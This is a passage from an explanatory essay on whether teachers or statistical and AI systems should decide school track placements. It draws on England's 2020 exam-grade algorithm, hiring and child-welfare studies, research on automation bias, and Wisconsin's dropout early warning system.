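Kvernbekk does not think professional judgement can replace evidence either. In *Evidence-based Practice?*, an episode of the ResponsAbility podcast, she calls evidence one voice in a discussion. She also warns against romanticising phronesis, Aristotle's term for practical wisdom, because practical judgement can be wrong. Teachers think about means and ends every day, she points out, though some activities, such as play, are worth doing for their own sake. Her view is a useful correction to any reading of Biesta that treats a teacher's values as a reason to ignore a forecast,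 because a teacher who wants Sam to flourish still needs to know whether Sam is likely to fail.

Biesta's argument is also difficult to use in defence of the teacher's authority, because he worries about evidence replacing wider democratic discussion as well as professional judgement. A teacher deciding alone can exclude parents and the public almost as completely as a system can. An elected school board could set the aims for a system that places children in tracks, much as staff did at the New York colleges. People would still control the aims, even though no teacher decided individual cases.

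However, a board can set only general aims and cannot decide in advance how much the brass band matters to Sam. The argument from the aims of education is strongest when families could reasonably want different things, as in the choice between a vocational and an academic track. In those cases it supports a conversation with Sam and the parents, in which the teacher has an important part but no special right to choose the goal. The argument is weaker when everyone wants the same thing, such as the mathematics course in which a pupil will learn most.

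### England's exam grades in 2020

England briefly replaced teachers' assessments across the country with a calculation. It set exam grades rather than placements, but A-level grades, which students usually receive at 18, largely determine which university courses they can enter. The calculation followed fixed statistical rules and did not use a language model.

In March 2020, the government cancelled that summer's exams because of the Covid-19 pandemic. For each subject, schools instead sent in the grade each student would most likely have achieved and a ranking of the students. Ofqual, England's exam regulator, wanted grades to mean the same at every school and to stay close to those of earlier years, and it expected the teachers' grades to be too generous. For most A-level groups, it therefore kept the rankings and replaced the grades.

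Its model started with the grades each school's students had achieved in that subject over the previous three years. If the 2020 students had done better or worse than their predecessors in earlier exams, the model adjusted the school's expected grades up or down. It then assigned those grades to students in rank order. The table shows an invented class of 20 whose earlier exam results match those of previous classes.

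| Grade | School's past share | Number the model gives | Number the teachers gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 2 | 4 |
| B | 30% | 6 | 7 |
| C | 40% | 8 | 7 |
| D | 20% | 4 | 2 |

The teachers gave the third-ranked student an A, but the model allows only two As, so that student gets a B. Seven of the 20 students get lower grades than their teachers gave them. A student's own work affects the result mainly through the ranking, which doesn't show whether the third student is nearly as good as the second or far behind. An exceptional student at a school with weak past results was especially at risk, because the model might not allow that school any top grades.

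Ofqual could not apply this method sensibly to very small groups, so it used the teachers' grades for groups of about five students or fewer and gave them some weight in groups of up to about 15. Private schools had more small classes and therefore kept more of their teachers' generous grades. The share of entries with an A or A* (the highest grade) rose by 4.7 percentage points at private schools and by 2 points at comprehensive schools, which admit pupils of all abilities.

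Students received their results on 13 August. The model had lowered 39.1 per cent of the grades that teachers submitted, or about 280,000, and raised 2.2 per cent. Most of the reductions were by one grade, but 3.5 per cent of all grades fell by two or more. Results were slightly better than in the previous year, with 27.6 per cent of entries getting an A or A*, up from 25.2 per cent in 2019. The model had kept national standards fairly steady, but some students lost university places because of how earlier students at their school had done.

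Students protested, and lawyers prepared challenges. Scotland had already abandoned a similar system on 11 August. The education secretary, Gavin Williamson, promised that schools in England could appeal using mock exam results. Ofqual published rules for those appeals on 15 August but suspended them within hours. On 17 August, Ofqual and the government withdrew the calculated grades and gave each student the higher of the teachers' grade and the model's grade. Ofqual's chair, Roger Taylor, later told a parliamentary committee that the fundamental mistake was believing that the public would ever accept the plan.

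The share of A-level entries in England with an A or A* then rose to 38.1 per cent, nearly 13 percentage points above 2019. Results for GCSEs, the exams pupils usually take at 16, came out after the change of policy. Across the United Kingdom, the share of GCSE entries with at least a grade 4, a standard pass, rose from 67.3 to 76.3 per cent.

Such a rise can happen without dishonesty, or even poor judgement about individual students. Suppose each of ten students has a 60 per cent chance of a B and a 40 per cent chance of a C. The most likely grade for each is a B, so a careful teacher submits ten Bs. In an exam, about six would get a B and four a C, but the teacher cannot know which four. Some teachers probably also gave borderline students the benefit of the doubt. Since the students never sat the exams, nobody can tell how much of the rise came from each cause, or whether the teachers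 or the model came closer to the grades individual students would have earned.

The case is good evidence against judging students largely by their school's history without giving them a workable way to object. It is weaker evidence against a placement system that uses a child's own record, and it provides little evidence about whether teachers forecast better. When the government cancelled exams again in 2021, teachers set the grades and no model replaced those grades. The share of A-level entries in England with an A or A* reached 44.3 per cent. Teachers could choose much of the material they assessed that year, which may explain part of the increase. A school that leaves placement decisions to its teachers could see a similar rise in recommendations for the higher track. If that track has a fixed number of places, the school will then need another way to choose among the recommended children.

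## The case for a system recommendation that educators can depart from

Meehl allowed that there is good reason to set a formula aside when someone knows an important fact it leaves out, such as a broken leg. The best argument for educators' judgement is that they sometimes know such a fact about a student. The two sides are therefore closer than they first appear. A third view, between them, is that a placement system's recommendation should usually take effect, but educators should be able to depart from it when they know something important about a child that the system doesn't take into account.

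Few people would object to that in principle, but educators have to pick the right children, which is difficult. An exception may well help Sam if the teacher rejects the 70 per cent forecast because the secondary school has just closed its homework club, but it probably won't if the teacher only has a feeling about Sam. A school that allows exceptions will get both kinds, and the mix depends partly on how it arranges the decision.

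### Ways to share the decision

One option is to treat the system as a second opinion, so that Sam's teacher records a recommendation before seeing the 70 per cent. *Do Test Scores Help Teachers Give Better Track Advice to Students?* examines a Dutch rule that lets teachers revise their track advice when a pupil's test results exceed expectations. Judging first protects against automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output without enough checking. According to *Automation bias in teachers’ evaluation of student writing*, a figure such as "87%" from software that detects AI-written text looks precise and may anchor teachers' view of an essay before they have assessed it in detail. A forecast about a child could anchor their judgement in the same way.

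Some direct evidence supports this order. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* reports a randomised experiment in which trainee teachers responded to written classroom scenarios. Those who made their own judgement before seeing an AI recommendation were less susceptible to bad advice. The researchers measured whether the trainees' final answers matched the recommendation, and they point out that someone who rejects bad advice may still choose another wrong answer.

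Educators' independent view is of little use if the school does nothing when they disagree with the system. Under a review rule, the school looks again at every child about whom they disagree. The college example of 100 students, based on Kuncel and colleagues' averages, shows what such a review could achieve.

| | Students | Formula right | Educators right |
|---|---|---|---|
| They agree | 80 | 58 | 58 |
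| They disagree | 20 | 12 | 8 |
| Total | 100 | 70 | 66 |

If the reviewers choose correctly for 15 of the 20, the total rises to 73. They have to get more than 12 right to justify the meeting, because the school could get 12 right by following the formula. Even a perfect review would raise the total only to 78, because nobody looks again at the 22 students about whom the formula and the educators make the same mistake. Teachers who rely mainly on the test scores in the case database will make many of the same errors as the system, and the review will miss those.

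A school can also include the teacher's overall opinion of a child in the formula as a rating, which Meijer and colleagues call mechanical synthesis. Suppose Sam's teacher rates Sam's suitability for the higher track from 1 to 5. Suppose also that, among past pupils with the same grades and scores, the chance of completion was four percentage points higher for each point above 3 and four lower for each point below. A rating of 2 would then lower Sam's forecast from 70 to 66 per cent.

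This protects against double counting. If teachers give low ratings mainly because of poor marks, which the formula already includes, the ratings will add little to the accuracy of forecasts for past students and will get a small weight. The weight is also the same for every child. But a school needs several years of ratings and later results to estimate that weight, and a fixed weight works badly for rare facts. The lowest possible rating would reduce Sam's forecast only to 62 per cent, even if the teacher had just learned that Sam was seriously ill. Teachers who understand the formula may also exaggerate their ratings to get the placement they want.

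Meijer and colleagues report that adding an overall rating generally doesn't make decisions better or worse than a simpler rule, unless the rating has a high weight. They see its main advantage as the sense of control it leaves the people deciding. They also describe a looser arrangement in which a person sees the formula's result and can then change it based on all the other information. They expect professionals to accept this more readily but to decide less accurately than the formula alone would.

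A default with exceptions is better suited to Sam's illness, because the teacher can stop the placement by giving a reason that the rule allows. The default protects Sam from a teacher whose standards change from one pupil to the next, while the teacher can still correct for a gap in the records. How much the default constrains the teacher depends on the procedure for exceptions. If "professional judgement" counts as a reason, the default is really only advice. If an exception requires three signatures within two days, the system's recommendation will often override the teacher's objection in practice.

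### The arithmetic of exceptions

When teachers reversed 20 of 100 forecasts in the earlier example, the number of correct ones fell from 70 to 66. A formula gives the result for any other choice of 20. Suppose the system recommends the right one of two placements for 70 of 100 children, and the two kinds of mistake are again equally serious. If the system is wrong about *w* of the 20 children for whom educators make exceptions, then:

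correct placements = 70 + w − (20 − w) = 50 + 2w

| How the educators choose the 20 children | System wrong about | Correct placements |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 6 | 62 |
| Better than at random | 8 | 66 |
| Well enough to break even | 10 | 70 |
| Well | 12 | 74 |
| Perfectly | 20 | 90 |

The system is wrong about 30 per cent of all the children, so educators who made 20 exceptions at random would correct 6 mistakes and introduce 14. Educators who correct 8 do better than chance, so they can recognise some of the system's errors, but they also introduce 12 mistakes. That leaves four more children in the wrong placement than if nobody had made any exceptions. Exceptions reduce the number of wrong placements only if more than half of them correct a mistake.

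A few careful exceptions can do nearly as much good as many less careful ones. Educators who make only five exceptions, and are right about four, raise the total to 73. Making 20 and being right about 12 raises it to 74 but takes far more work. A school might therefore limit the number of exceptions each teacher can make. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, mention theoretical work by Frankel showing that such a cap is an employer's best choice under some conditions. The cap would need to be flexible, because it becomes unfair when one teacher has several students in the same year who are real broken-leg cases.

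The 70 per cent is an average, and some recommendations are much more likely to be right than others. If 20 children's recommendations each have a 55 per cent chance of being right, about nine will be wrong, and a teacher needs only a little extra information to improve on one by reversing it. If the chance is 95 per cent, only one of the 20 is likely to be wrong, and only a decisive fact should change a placement. A school could reasonably accept a weaker reason for departing from a recommendation when its chance of being right is close to 50 per cent.

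The break-even point shifts when one kind of misplacement is worse than the other. Suppose a school thinks putting a capable child in the lower track is twice as bad as putting a struggling child in the higher one. Moving a child up against the system's advice is then worthwhile if the system has more than a one-in-three chance of being wrong, while moving a child down requires more than a two-in-three chance. Sam's teacher, who wants to reject a recommendation for the higher track, would have to meet the stricter test. Wake County's guidelines also make it harder to move a child down, since teachers there may request a higher placement but only parents may request a lower one.

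### When managers and students could depart from a formula

Employers have tried the middle approach on a large scale. Hoffman and colleagues studied 15 firms that hired people for simple service work, comparable to data entry or answering calls. The firms introduced an online test that rated applicants green, yellow or red, with green the most promising. Managers saw the ratings and were encouraged to use them, but could still hire whomever they preferred. An algorithm produced the ratings by linking test answers to other workers' later performance, so the arrangement resembles a placement system used as advice.

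The researchers measured success by how long workers stayed. This mattered to the firms because the median worker left after 99 days, having spent the first few weeks in paid training. Introducing the test lengthened the average stay by about a quarter, even though managers could still make exceptions. The gain was smaller at locations where managers made more exceptions.

An exception meant hiring a lower-rated applicant over a higher-rated one. On average, managers made 22 per cent of the exceptions they could have made, though some made many more than others. Among managers hiring at the same location from similar applicants, those with an exception rate one standard deviation higher (a fairly typical difference between managers) hired people who stayed for about 6 per cent less time.

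Hoffman and colleagues also followed applicants whom managers passed over and then hired in a later month. Green applicants passed over for a red one stayed about 14 per cent longer than the reds hired before them, and yellow applicants passed over for a red one stayed about 12 per cent longer. Greens passed over for a yellow stayed only 4 per cent longer, a difference that could have been chance. The managers did not seem to be accepting shorter stays in return for better workers. Six of the firms had some records of output per hour, and these show no sign that exceptions improved it.

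The firms did not record job offers, so some apparent exceptions may have occurred because green applicants turned the job down. The result held when the researchers looked only at groups with at least as many green applicants as jobs, which makes that explanation less likely. The differences between managers were also not randomly assigned. The study is still strong evidence that people make bad exceptions when left to themselves, because it covers 91,000 hires made under the test. It is weaker evidence about Sam's teacher, because the managers mostly did not supervise the people they hired. Hoffman and colleagues warn that private knowledge may be more useful in complex jobs or where managers work with the people they assess.

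In *Education Increases Decision-Rule Use*, an experiment on university admissions in the Netherlands, Neumann, Hengeveld and colleagues (2021) tested whether training helps. They asked 171 people, most of them students, to predict the first-year grades of real psychology applicants. For each applicant, participants saw the high school average, an admission test score, a short personal statement and the prediction of a formula that used only the average and the test score. They could follow the formula or not. After each of their 20 predictions they learned the applicant's actual grade, and a month later they predicted 20 more.

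Some participants first watched a ten-minute video explaining why formulas predict better and why adjusting them usually makes predictions worse. On the Dutch ten-point scale, they departed from the formula by 0.39 points on average, compared with 0.52 for the rest. Their predictions were also more accurate that day. A month later they still kept closer to the formula, but their advantage in accuracy had nearly disappeared. Seeing the actual grades did not lead participants to use the formula more within a session.

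In every group, the formula's predictions correlated more strongly with the real grades than the participants' predictions did. The difference in correlation was 0.19 for people who had neither the video nor a cash reward for accuracy, and 0.10 for those who had both. However, the participants had little chance of outperforming the formula. The only extra information they had was the personal statement, and another analysis of the same applicants found that it didn't improve predictions based on the grades and the test. Many participants used it anyway. A teacher who knows that a student was recently ill has more useful information than the participants did.

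### Child-welfare workers and a faulty score

The best evidence for letting people depart from a system comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Call workers at a child-welfare hotline there decide whether to investigate a report of abuse or neglect. In August 2016 the county gave them a statistical model that scored each case from 1 to 20. Investigation became the default for the cases at greatest risk, and workers needed a supervisor's approval to close one without investigating.

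The county later discovered that a technical fault had put wrong values into the model. Most scores were still correct or nearly so, but some were too high or too low, and the workers had not known this. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores workers saw with the scores they should have seen. Deliberately setting up such a test with real children would have been unethical.

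Among cases that the screen labelled for investigation by default, workers investigated 66 per cent. Where the corrected score would not have produced that label, they investigated 57 per cent. They were therefore somewhat better than chance at noticing a false alarm, although more than half of the false alarms still led to an investigation. (Some of those investigations may have been justified by what the caller said.)

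The workers did much better with scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of those that should have scored higher and about 30 per cent of the others. When social workers then visited the families, they offered services in more than half of the underestimated cases, compared with 15 per cent of the others. A computer acting alone on the wrong scores would have missed many of these children.

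De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest why this worked. The workers could open the original records, which contained the correct information, and could also draw on the phone call itself. They had also learned to do the job before the score existed, and the researchers wonder whether people who start work with the score will manage as well. Similarly, a teacher who has always had a forecast may never learn to recommend a track without one.

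The workers were catching errors in the data, which are easier to catch than errors in a prediction. If the case database gives Sam another pupil's test score, a teacher who can see the entry will probably notice. Teachers would find it much harder to tell that a forecast from correct data will turn out wrong, and De-Arteaga and colleagues say people are less reliable at predicting which students will succeed. Allegheny County's experience therefore strongly supports showing teachers the facts behind a recommendation and letting them stop it when a fact is wrong, but it gives less support for letting them reject a forecast because they disagree with it.

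### Combinations of people and AI

These cases fit a broader pattern. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023 that measured how well people, an AI system and the two together did the same task. It reports the differences as Hedges' g, which is roughly the gap between two averages in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

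People working with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64, but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23. For tasks in which people chose from a fixed set of options, as in a placement decision, the loss was 0.27. In more than 95 per cent of the combinations, a person received the AI's output and then made the final choice, so the results are mainly about AI as an adviser.

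The outcome depended heavily on whether the person or the AI was better alone. When the AI was better, adding a person reduced performance by 0.54 compared with the AI alone. When the person was better, the combination beat both, by 0.46. One of the experiments showed both effects with the same kind of participants and interface.

| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
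| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues think that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. People who could barely recognise a fake review could not tell which of the AI's verdicts were wrong. This is a problem for a school that adopts a system because its teachers forecast poorly, then relies on those teachers to correct it. Before deciding how freely teachers may depart from the system's recommendation, the school needs to know how well the teachers and the system each make that particular decision alone.

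Comparison with the better of the two is a demanding test. A school that has measured neither its teachers nor its system can't know in advance which to follow, so the gain over people alone also matters to it. The experiments' results also varied enormously, and few of the experiments resembled a school, so an average across doctors, students and paid online participants doing different tasks is a poor guide to the size of any effect on track recommendations.

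Newer AI has not changed the pattern so far. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covered 420 papers on generative AI, which produces text or images. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53, and worse than the better of the two, by 0.35. The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because most experiments did not test the AI alone. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only small samples by hand, so they may have missed errors. They also excluded simple predictive models, so the results apply more to a chatbot that advises teachers than to an equation like the New York colleges'.

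In the later analysis, combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task. The earlier analysis found only three experiments that divided the work in advance, with a gain too uncertain to count for much, and neither result proves that dividing the work was the cause. Still, dividing the work makes sense for placement decisions. The system could estimate Sam's chance of completing the higher track, and the teacher could say whether anything about Sam's circumstances makes the earlier pupils a poor comparison. The family could still say which future they want.

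### Accepting too much and rejecting too much

Automation bias can lead someone who checks a system to miss a problem because the system did not flag it (an error of omission) or to act on a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it (an error of commission). A teacher might overlook a gifted child whom the system placed in the ordinary course, or send Sam to the lower track because the system recommended it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that the problem persists with new AI tools and seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for their decisions. Time pressure makes it worse, according to studies that De-Arteaga and colleagues cite, which matters if a school plans to confirm 200 placements in an afternoon.

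The opposite failure is algorithm aversion, in which people stop using a formula after they see it make mistakes, even if they would make more mistakes without it. This can easily happen in schools, where a system that is right 70 per cent of the time will be wrong about seven or eight pupils in a class of 25. If teachers hear about those mistakes but rarely learn how their own recommendations turned out, the system will look worse than it is.

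De-Arteaga and colleagues observe that researchers have mostly found automation bias in tasks where a person could in principle check the answer, such as flying an aircraft or diagnosing a disease. They have mostly found aversion to algorithms in predictions of what people will do, including how students will perform on an MBA course. A track recommendation is also a prediction of what a person will do, so teachers may be more inclined to dismiss a placement system than to obey it. Experienced teachers in particular may trust their own forecasts. But a counsellor with hundreds of pupils could easily accept the system's recommendations too readily, and one school may have both problems.

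People are more willing to use a formula when they have some control over it, which is a practical reason to allow exceptions even where they slightly reduce accuracy. If a system would place 70 students out of 100 correctly and bad exceptions undo four of those placements, 66 students are still placed correctly, compared with 60 if educators refuse to look at the system and get 60 right on their own. If educators would have followed the system anyway, allowing exceptions loses four correct placements and gains nothing.

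### Experiments with teachers and tutors

Recent experiments in education have found both kinds of failure. In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) asked 47 trained tutors and 48 people without that training to judge whether a tutor's praise of a student was effective. Praise counted as effective if it credited the student's effort and was specific about what the student did well. Participants worked with and without advice from GPT-4, a language model. The researchers chose the examples so that the model was right 80 per cent of the time.

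| | Tutors right | Others right |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 70% | 71% |
| AI verdict only | 70% | 74% |
| AI verdict with highlighting and written reasons | 73% | 77% |

On average, neither group reached the 80 per cent accuracy they would have had by always agreeing with the model. The tutors rejected more of its correct advice, and the others accepted more of its wrong advice. When the model gave a wrong verdict with no explanation, tutors were wrong 66 per cent of the time and the others 76 per cent, compared with 52 and 54 per cent on such cases without AI. Written reasons made people more likely to follow bad advice, and all the explanations took extra time without clearly improving accuracy. In a school, explanations may mainly reassure teachers rather than keep them alert.

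The tutors were 22 years old on average, so this is not a test of veteran teachers. The participants also knew only what they read about the student, which was the same text the model received, so they lacked the knowledge a teacher gains from teaching a child for a year.

The Educator's *AI-generated grades less likely to be challenged by teachers* describes a much larger experiment, in which 1,300 teachers reviewed identical student work with a deliberately wrong score, labelled as coming from either an AI or another teacher. When the score was too harsh, the resulting gap in fairness was 22 per cent larger under the AI label. When it was too generous, the label made no detectable difference. The study itself, *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, found that for harsh scores the label had a clear effect among teachers who were under 51, had a higher degree or rated high in technological literacy,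 and an effect close to zero among older teachers and those with low technological literacy. Some of these differences between groups may be chance.

The harsh scores are the troubling result for placement decisions. If teachers responded to track recommendations in the same way, they would be less likely to help a child whom the system wrongly recommended for the lower track than a child whom a colleague had underestimated. A legal duty of human oversight would not prevent this if the human agreed with the system. But the result may not carry over, because changing a grade on a piece of work in front of you is a different task from forecasting six years of school.

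The findings from other occupations apply only partly to teachers. Hiring managers had an interview, and the Dutch participants had a personal statement of no predictive value. Neither group knew the people they judged nearly as well as a teacher knows a pupil. Teachers' exceptions may therefore not be as bad, but teachers' confidence in them doesn't show that they are good, since Hoffman's managers presumably believed in their exceptions too. The lesson about access to the original records seems the safest to apply to schools, because it depends least on the occupation.

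A district could find out whether its educators are right to depart from the recommendation by recording each exception, the reason for it and what happened to the child. If 12 out of 20 exceptions turned out to be right, that could easily be luck, since someone who was right only half the time would have about a one in four chance of doing at least that well. With 120 right out of 200, luck would be an unlikely explanation. Few schools make 200 exceptions in a year, so several would have to pool their records. Even then, they would not know how each child would have done in the other track, and a child who does well in the lower track might have done well in the higher one.

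A trial in about 400 Italian middle schools comes closest to testing a placement system with real track recommendations. The AEA RCT Registry, a registry of economics experiments, lists it as running from March 2024 to February 2027. In one part of the trial, teachers receive a simple algorithmic recommendation on whether a pupil is likely to excel in the more demanding scientific tracks of high school. The trial mainly aims to close gender gaps in teachers' recommendations. The algorithm helps teachers predict performance, but they don't have to justify rejecting its recommendation.

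## How well one child's school results can be predicted

If Sam enters the higher track and drops out after two years, the 70 per cent forecast may still have been right, because it implied that about 30 in every 100 such pupils would not complete the track. One pupil's result can't show whether the forecast was accurate, so a school has to take many pupils who received the same forecast and count how many completed the track. A system is well calibrated if about 70 per cent of the pupils with a 70 per cent forecast complete the track, about 40 per cent of those with a 40 per cent forecast do, and so on.

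A well-calibrated system can still be poor at distinguishing pupils who will complete the higher track from those who won't. Suppose two systems make forecasts for the same 100 pupils, of whom 70 will complete it.

| System | Forecast | Pupils | Complete the track | Do not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 100 | 70 | 30 |
| B | 90% | 60 | 54 | 6 |
| B | 40% | 40 | 16 | 24 |

Both systems are perfectly calibrated. If the school treats any forecast above 50 per cent as a prediction of success, System A is right for 70 pupils and System B for 78. System B is more useful, but it gives the same 90 per cent forecast to six pupils who will drop out and 54 who will not.

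A teacher can therefore expect Sam to be one of the 30 without contradicting a 70 per cent forecast. The teacher is claiming to be able to tell apart pupils whose records look the same, which is possible but needs its own evidence.

### The Fragile Families Challenge

Better records should remove some of this uncertainty. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes a contest that tested how much detailed records improve predictions. The contest used data from a study of children born in large American cities around 2000. Researchers had interviewed the parents, the children and their teachers, tested the children's vocabulary and reading, and visited their homes. By the time the children were nine, the data contained 12,942 variables about 4,242 families.

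The contest's organisers gave each team all of this, plus six outcomes at age 15, including the child's grade average, for half the families. The teams had to predict the withheld outcomes for the other half. In 2017, 160 teams submitted valid predictions, and many used machine learning.

The organisers scored the predictions with a version of R²:

R² = 1 − (the model's total squared error ÷ the total squared error from guessing the average for everyone)

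A perfect model has an R² of 1, and a model no better than guessing the average has an R² of 0. The best R² for grades was about 0.2. Because R² is based on squared errors, a score of 0.2 reduces the typical error by only about a tenth. If guessing the average gives a typical error of 0.70 grade points, the model's typical error is about 0.63.

The organisers also built a model with only four variables. Three were the mother's race or ethnicity, marital status and education when the child was born. The fourth was the outcome itself, or something close to it, measured at age nine. This model did only slightly worse than the best entry and beat many of the others.

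More sophisticated methods would probably not have helped much. The teams used a variety of techniques, yet even the two most different sets of predictions were closer to each other than the best set was to the actual results. The teams also tended to be wrong about the same children, especially those with unusually high or low grades, who are often the children a school most needs advice about.

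A placement system might do better than this, because a school has recent marks and test scores, while the contest relied on surveys that stopped six years before the outcome. In Kuncel and colleagues' meta-analysis, formulas for predicting grades had an average correlation of 0.58 with actual grades, which corresponds to about a third of the variation. Salganik and colleagues warn that predictability is likely to differ between settings. Their result is still a good reason to doubt that a school can make a child's future predictable by collecting thousands of facts about the family.

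### How accurately teachers judge pupils

Researchers have mostly tested teachers on the easier task of judging how well pupils are doing now, and compared their answers with standardised test results. *Absolute and Relative Judgment Accuracy* reports that Südkamp and colleagues' 2012 meta-analysis of 75 studies found an average correlation of 0.63, with results in individual studies ranging from −0.03 to 0.84. Teachers did better when they knew which test their judgements would be compared with.

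*Teachers' judgment accuracy* (Kaufmann, 2024) combined 122 studies of nearly 86,000 students, including those in the 2012 analysis, and found an average correlation of 0.58 between teachers' ratings and students' test scores. Correcting for the imperfect reliability of both measures raised the figure to 0.65. Accuracy was about the same in mathematics and language. Teachers are less accurate about general cognitive ability, with an average correlation of 0.43 across 33 studies cited in *What Do Teachers Think About Their Students' Inclusion?*

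At a correlation of 0.58, the teacher and the test put about 70 of every 100 pupils in the same half, top or bottom. In some of the other 30 cases the teacher may be right and the test wrong, for instance when a child was ill on the day of the test.

A correlation also measures only whether teachers rank pupils correctly. A teacher who overestimates every pupil's score by ten points has a perfect correlation, but would send too many pupils to the higher track if the cut-off were a fixed score. The studies show that most teachers have a fairly good idea of how their pupils are doing now, but none measured how well teachers forecast results several years away.

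Wolfram (2025), in *Large language models predict cognition and education*, used both language-model technology and teachers' assessments to study children from a survey of people born in Britain in one week of 1958. At age 11, the children had each written an essay of about 250 words, imagining that they were 25. Their teachers had rated their general knowledge, number work, use of books and speaking, and had described their behaviour.

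Wolfram used a language model to convert each essay into 1,536 numbers that represent its meaning, and added several hundred measures of vocabulary, readability and errors. He then trained one set of formulas to predict later outcomes from the essays and another to predict them from the teachers' ratings. The essays predicted how far people got in education about as well as the ratings did. Together, the essays, the ratings and genetic data explained 38 per cent of the differences in how far people got.

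A machine extracted a striking amount of information from a single page of a child's writing. The teachers only supplied ratings, which a formula turned into a forecast. The study therefore compares two sources of information and doesn't show whether a teacher's own prediction would have been better or worse than the machine's. The essays also had no consequences for the children. If an essay decided which track a child entered, parents would soon start helping with it.

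### Wisconsin's early warning system

Wisconsin used individual forecasts statewide for about a decade. Its Dropout Early Warning System, introduced in 2012, estimated each middle-school pupil's chance of graduating from high school within four years. It was designed to help schools choose which pupils to help first and did not make placement decisions. Counsellors mainly used it to sort students entering ninth grade, at about age 14.

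The system used more than 40 facts about each pupil, including attendance, suspensions, changes of school, state test scores, race, family income and the school attended. Every year the state's education department trained new models for each grade. Most were combinations of decision trees, which divide pupils into groups through a series of questions about their records, and none were language models.

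The result was a score from 0 to 100 with a margin of error, usually about three points. The department compared it with a threshold of 78.5. A pupil got a high-risk label if the score plus the margin was below the threshold, and a low-risk label if the score minus the margin was above it. Everyone else got a moderate-risk label.

Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023), in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, checked the forecasts for about 215,000 eighth-graders against what happened to them. Nearly 97 per cent of the low-risk pupils graduated on time, compared with 83 per cent of the moderate-risk pupils and just under 70 per cent of the high-risk pupils. Applied to 1,000 typical pupils, those percentages give roughly these numbers:

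| Label | Pupils | Graduated on time | Did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | 110 | 77 | 33 |
| Moderate risk | 60 | 50 | 10 |
| Low risk | 830 | 805 | 25 |

The labels clearly separate groups with different risks, but about seven in ten pupils labelled high-risk graduated on time, and only about half of those who did not graduate on time had that label. Some of the high-risk pupils who graduated on time may have done so because the label got them help, so the label was not necessarily wrong for all of them. Using the label to offer tutoring would have done little harm to pupils who didn't need it, but using it to keep pupils out of a demanding course would have excluded many who could have coped.

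According to the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction's guide for schools, *WISEdash for Districts Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) Dashboards*, a score of 60 meant that 60 per cent of similar pupils in earlier years had graduated on time. Perdomo and colleagues found that the scores were consistently too low. About 80 per cent of non-White pupils with scores of about 60 graduated, as did about 80 per cent of White pupils with scores of around 35. These gaps were much larger than the three-point margin of error.

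Higher scores still went with higher graduation rates, and Perdomo and colleagues consider the miscalibration mostly harmless for a system meant to rank pupils. The exception is the gap between groups. The scores were more accurate for non-White pupils, but a school that helped the lowest-scoring pupils first would have reached White pupils before non-White pupils who were equally likely to need help.

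### What the warnings achieved

To estimate whether the labels helped, Perdomo and colleagues compared pupils just below a threshold with pupils just above it. The two groups had almost identical scores, so any sudden difference in graduation should come from the label. Labelling pupils high-risk instead of moderate-risk raised their graduation rate by an estimated 5 percentage points, about the gap between a somewhat below-average Wisconsin school and a very good one. But the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from −2 to 12 points, so the true effect could be zero. Labelling pupils moderate-risk instead of low-risk added an estimated 2 points, with similar uncertainty.

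The weak result may be due less to the forecasts than to how they were used. The department recommended that schools start with high-risk pupils, but *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that the department never prescribed what to do for them and that nobody systematically recorded what schools did. Perdomo and colleagues also describe a randomised trial of an early warning system in 73 schools in three Midwestern states. After a year, chronic absence had fallen slightly, but suspensions and the share of students with low grades had not changed.

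Perdomo and colleagues then asked whether Wisconsin needed individual forecasts. They trained one model on all the data and another only on facts about schools and districts, such as school size, spending and local income, and tested both on about 40,000 pupils. Of the 11 per cent of pupils the full model ranked at greatest risk, 61 per cent graduated on time, compared with 68 per cent of the same-sized group chosen by the school-level model. Many pupils in both groups did not graduate on time, so a programme that raised graduation by 5 percentage points would have helped about as many pupils in either group.

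This worked because Wisconsin's districts are highly segregated by income. Five of the state's more than 500 high schools accounted for a tenth of the students who left without a diploma. Perdomo told The Markup (2023), a news outlet that had investigated the system, that school-level forecasts are also a more practical way to raise graduation rates, since a state can send money or training to a struggling school. The main drawback is that a struggling pupil in a successful district gets the same score as everyone else there.

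Predictions that don't distinguish between classmates are no use for placement, because a school has to choose between its own pupils. A system's overall accuracy can therefore be misleading. One common measure is the chance that a system ranks a randomly chosen graduate above a randomly chosen non-graduate, with ties counting as half. Wisconsin's system scored 0.80 on this measure. Suppose two schools are the same size, and 95 per cent of pupils graduate at one and 70 per cent at the other. A system that gave every pupil their school's graduation rate would score about 0.72, even though it could not distinguish between classmates.

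Perdomo and colleagues found that among students in the same school environment, test scores and other individual facts were only weakly related to graduation. A child's own attainment probably matters more for completing a demanding track than for graduating from high school. Even so, a school considering a placement system should ask how accurately it ranks pupils within one school, rather than accept a statewide figure.

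In October 2023, the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction told districts that it was pausing the system while it explored tools that would better meet schools' needs, and advised them to use local data instead. The scores disappeared from its website on 12 October, and the notice was still there in August 2026. The state's on-time graduation rate reached 92 per cent in 2024–25, according to the department's *New, certified student data available on DPI’s WISEdash Public Portal*. Many other things affect graduation, so this doesn't prove the system was useless, but schools have evidently managed without it.

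### Other schools and later years

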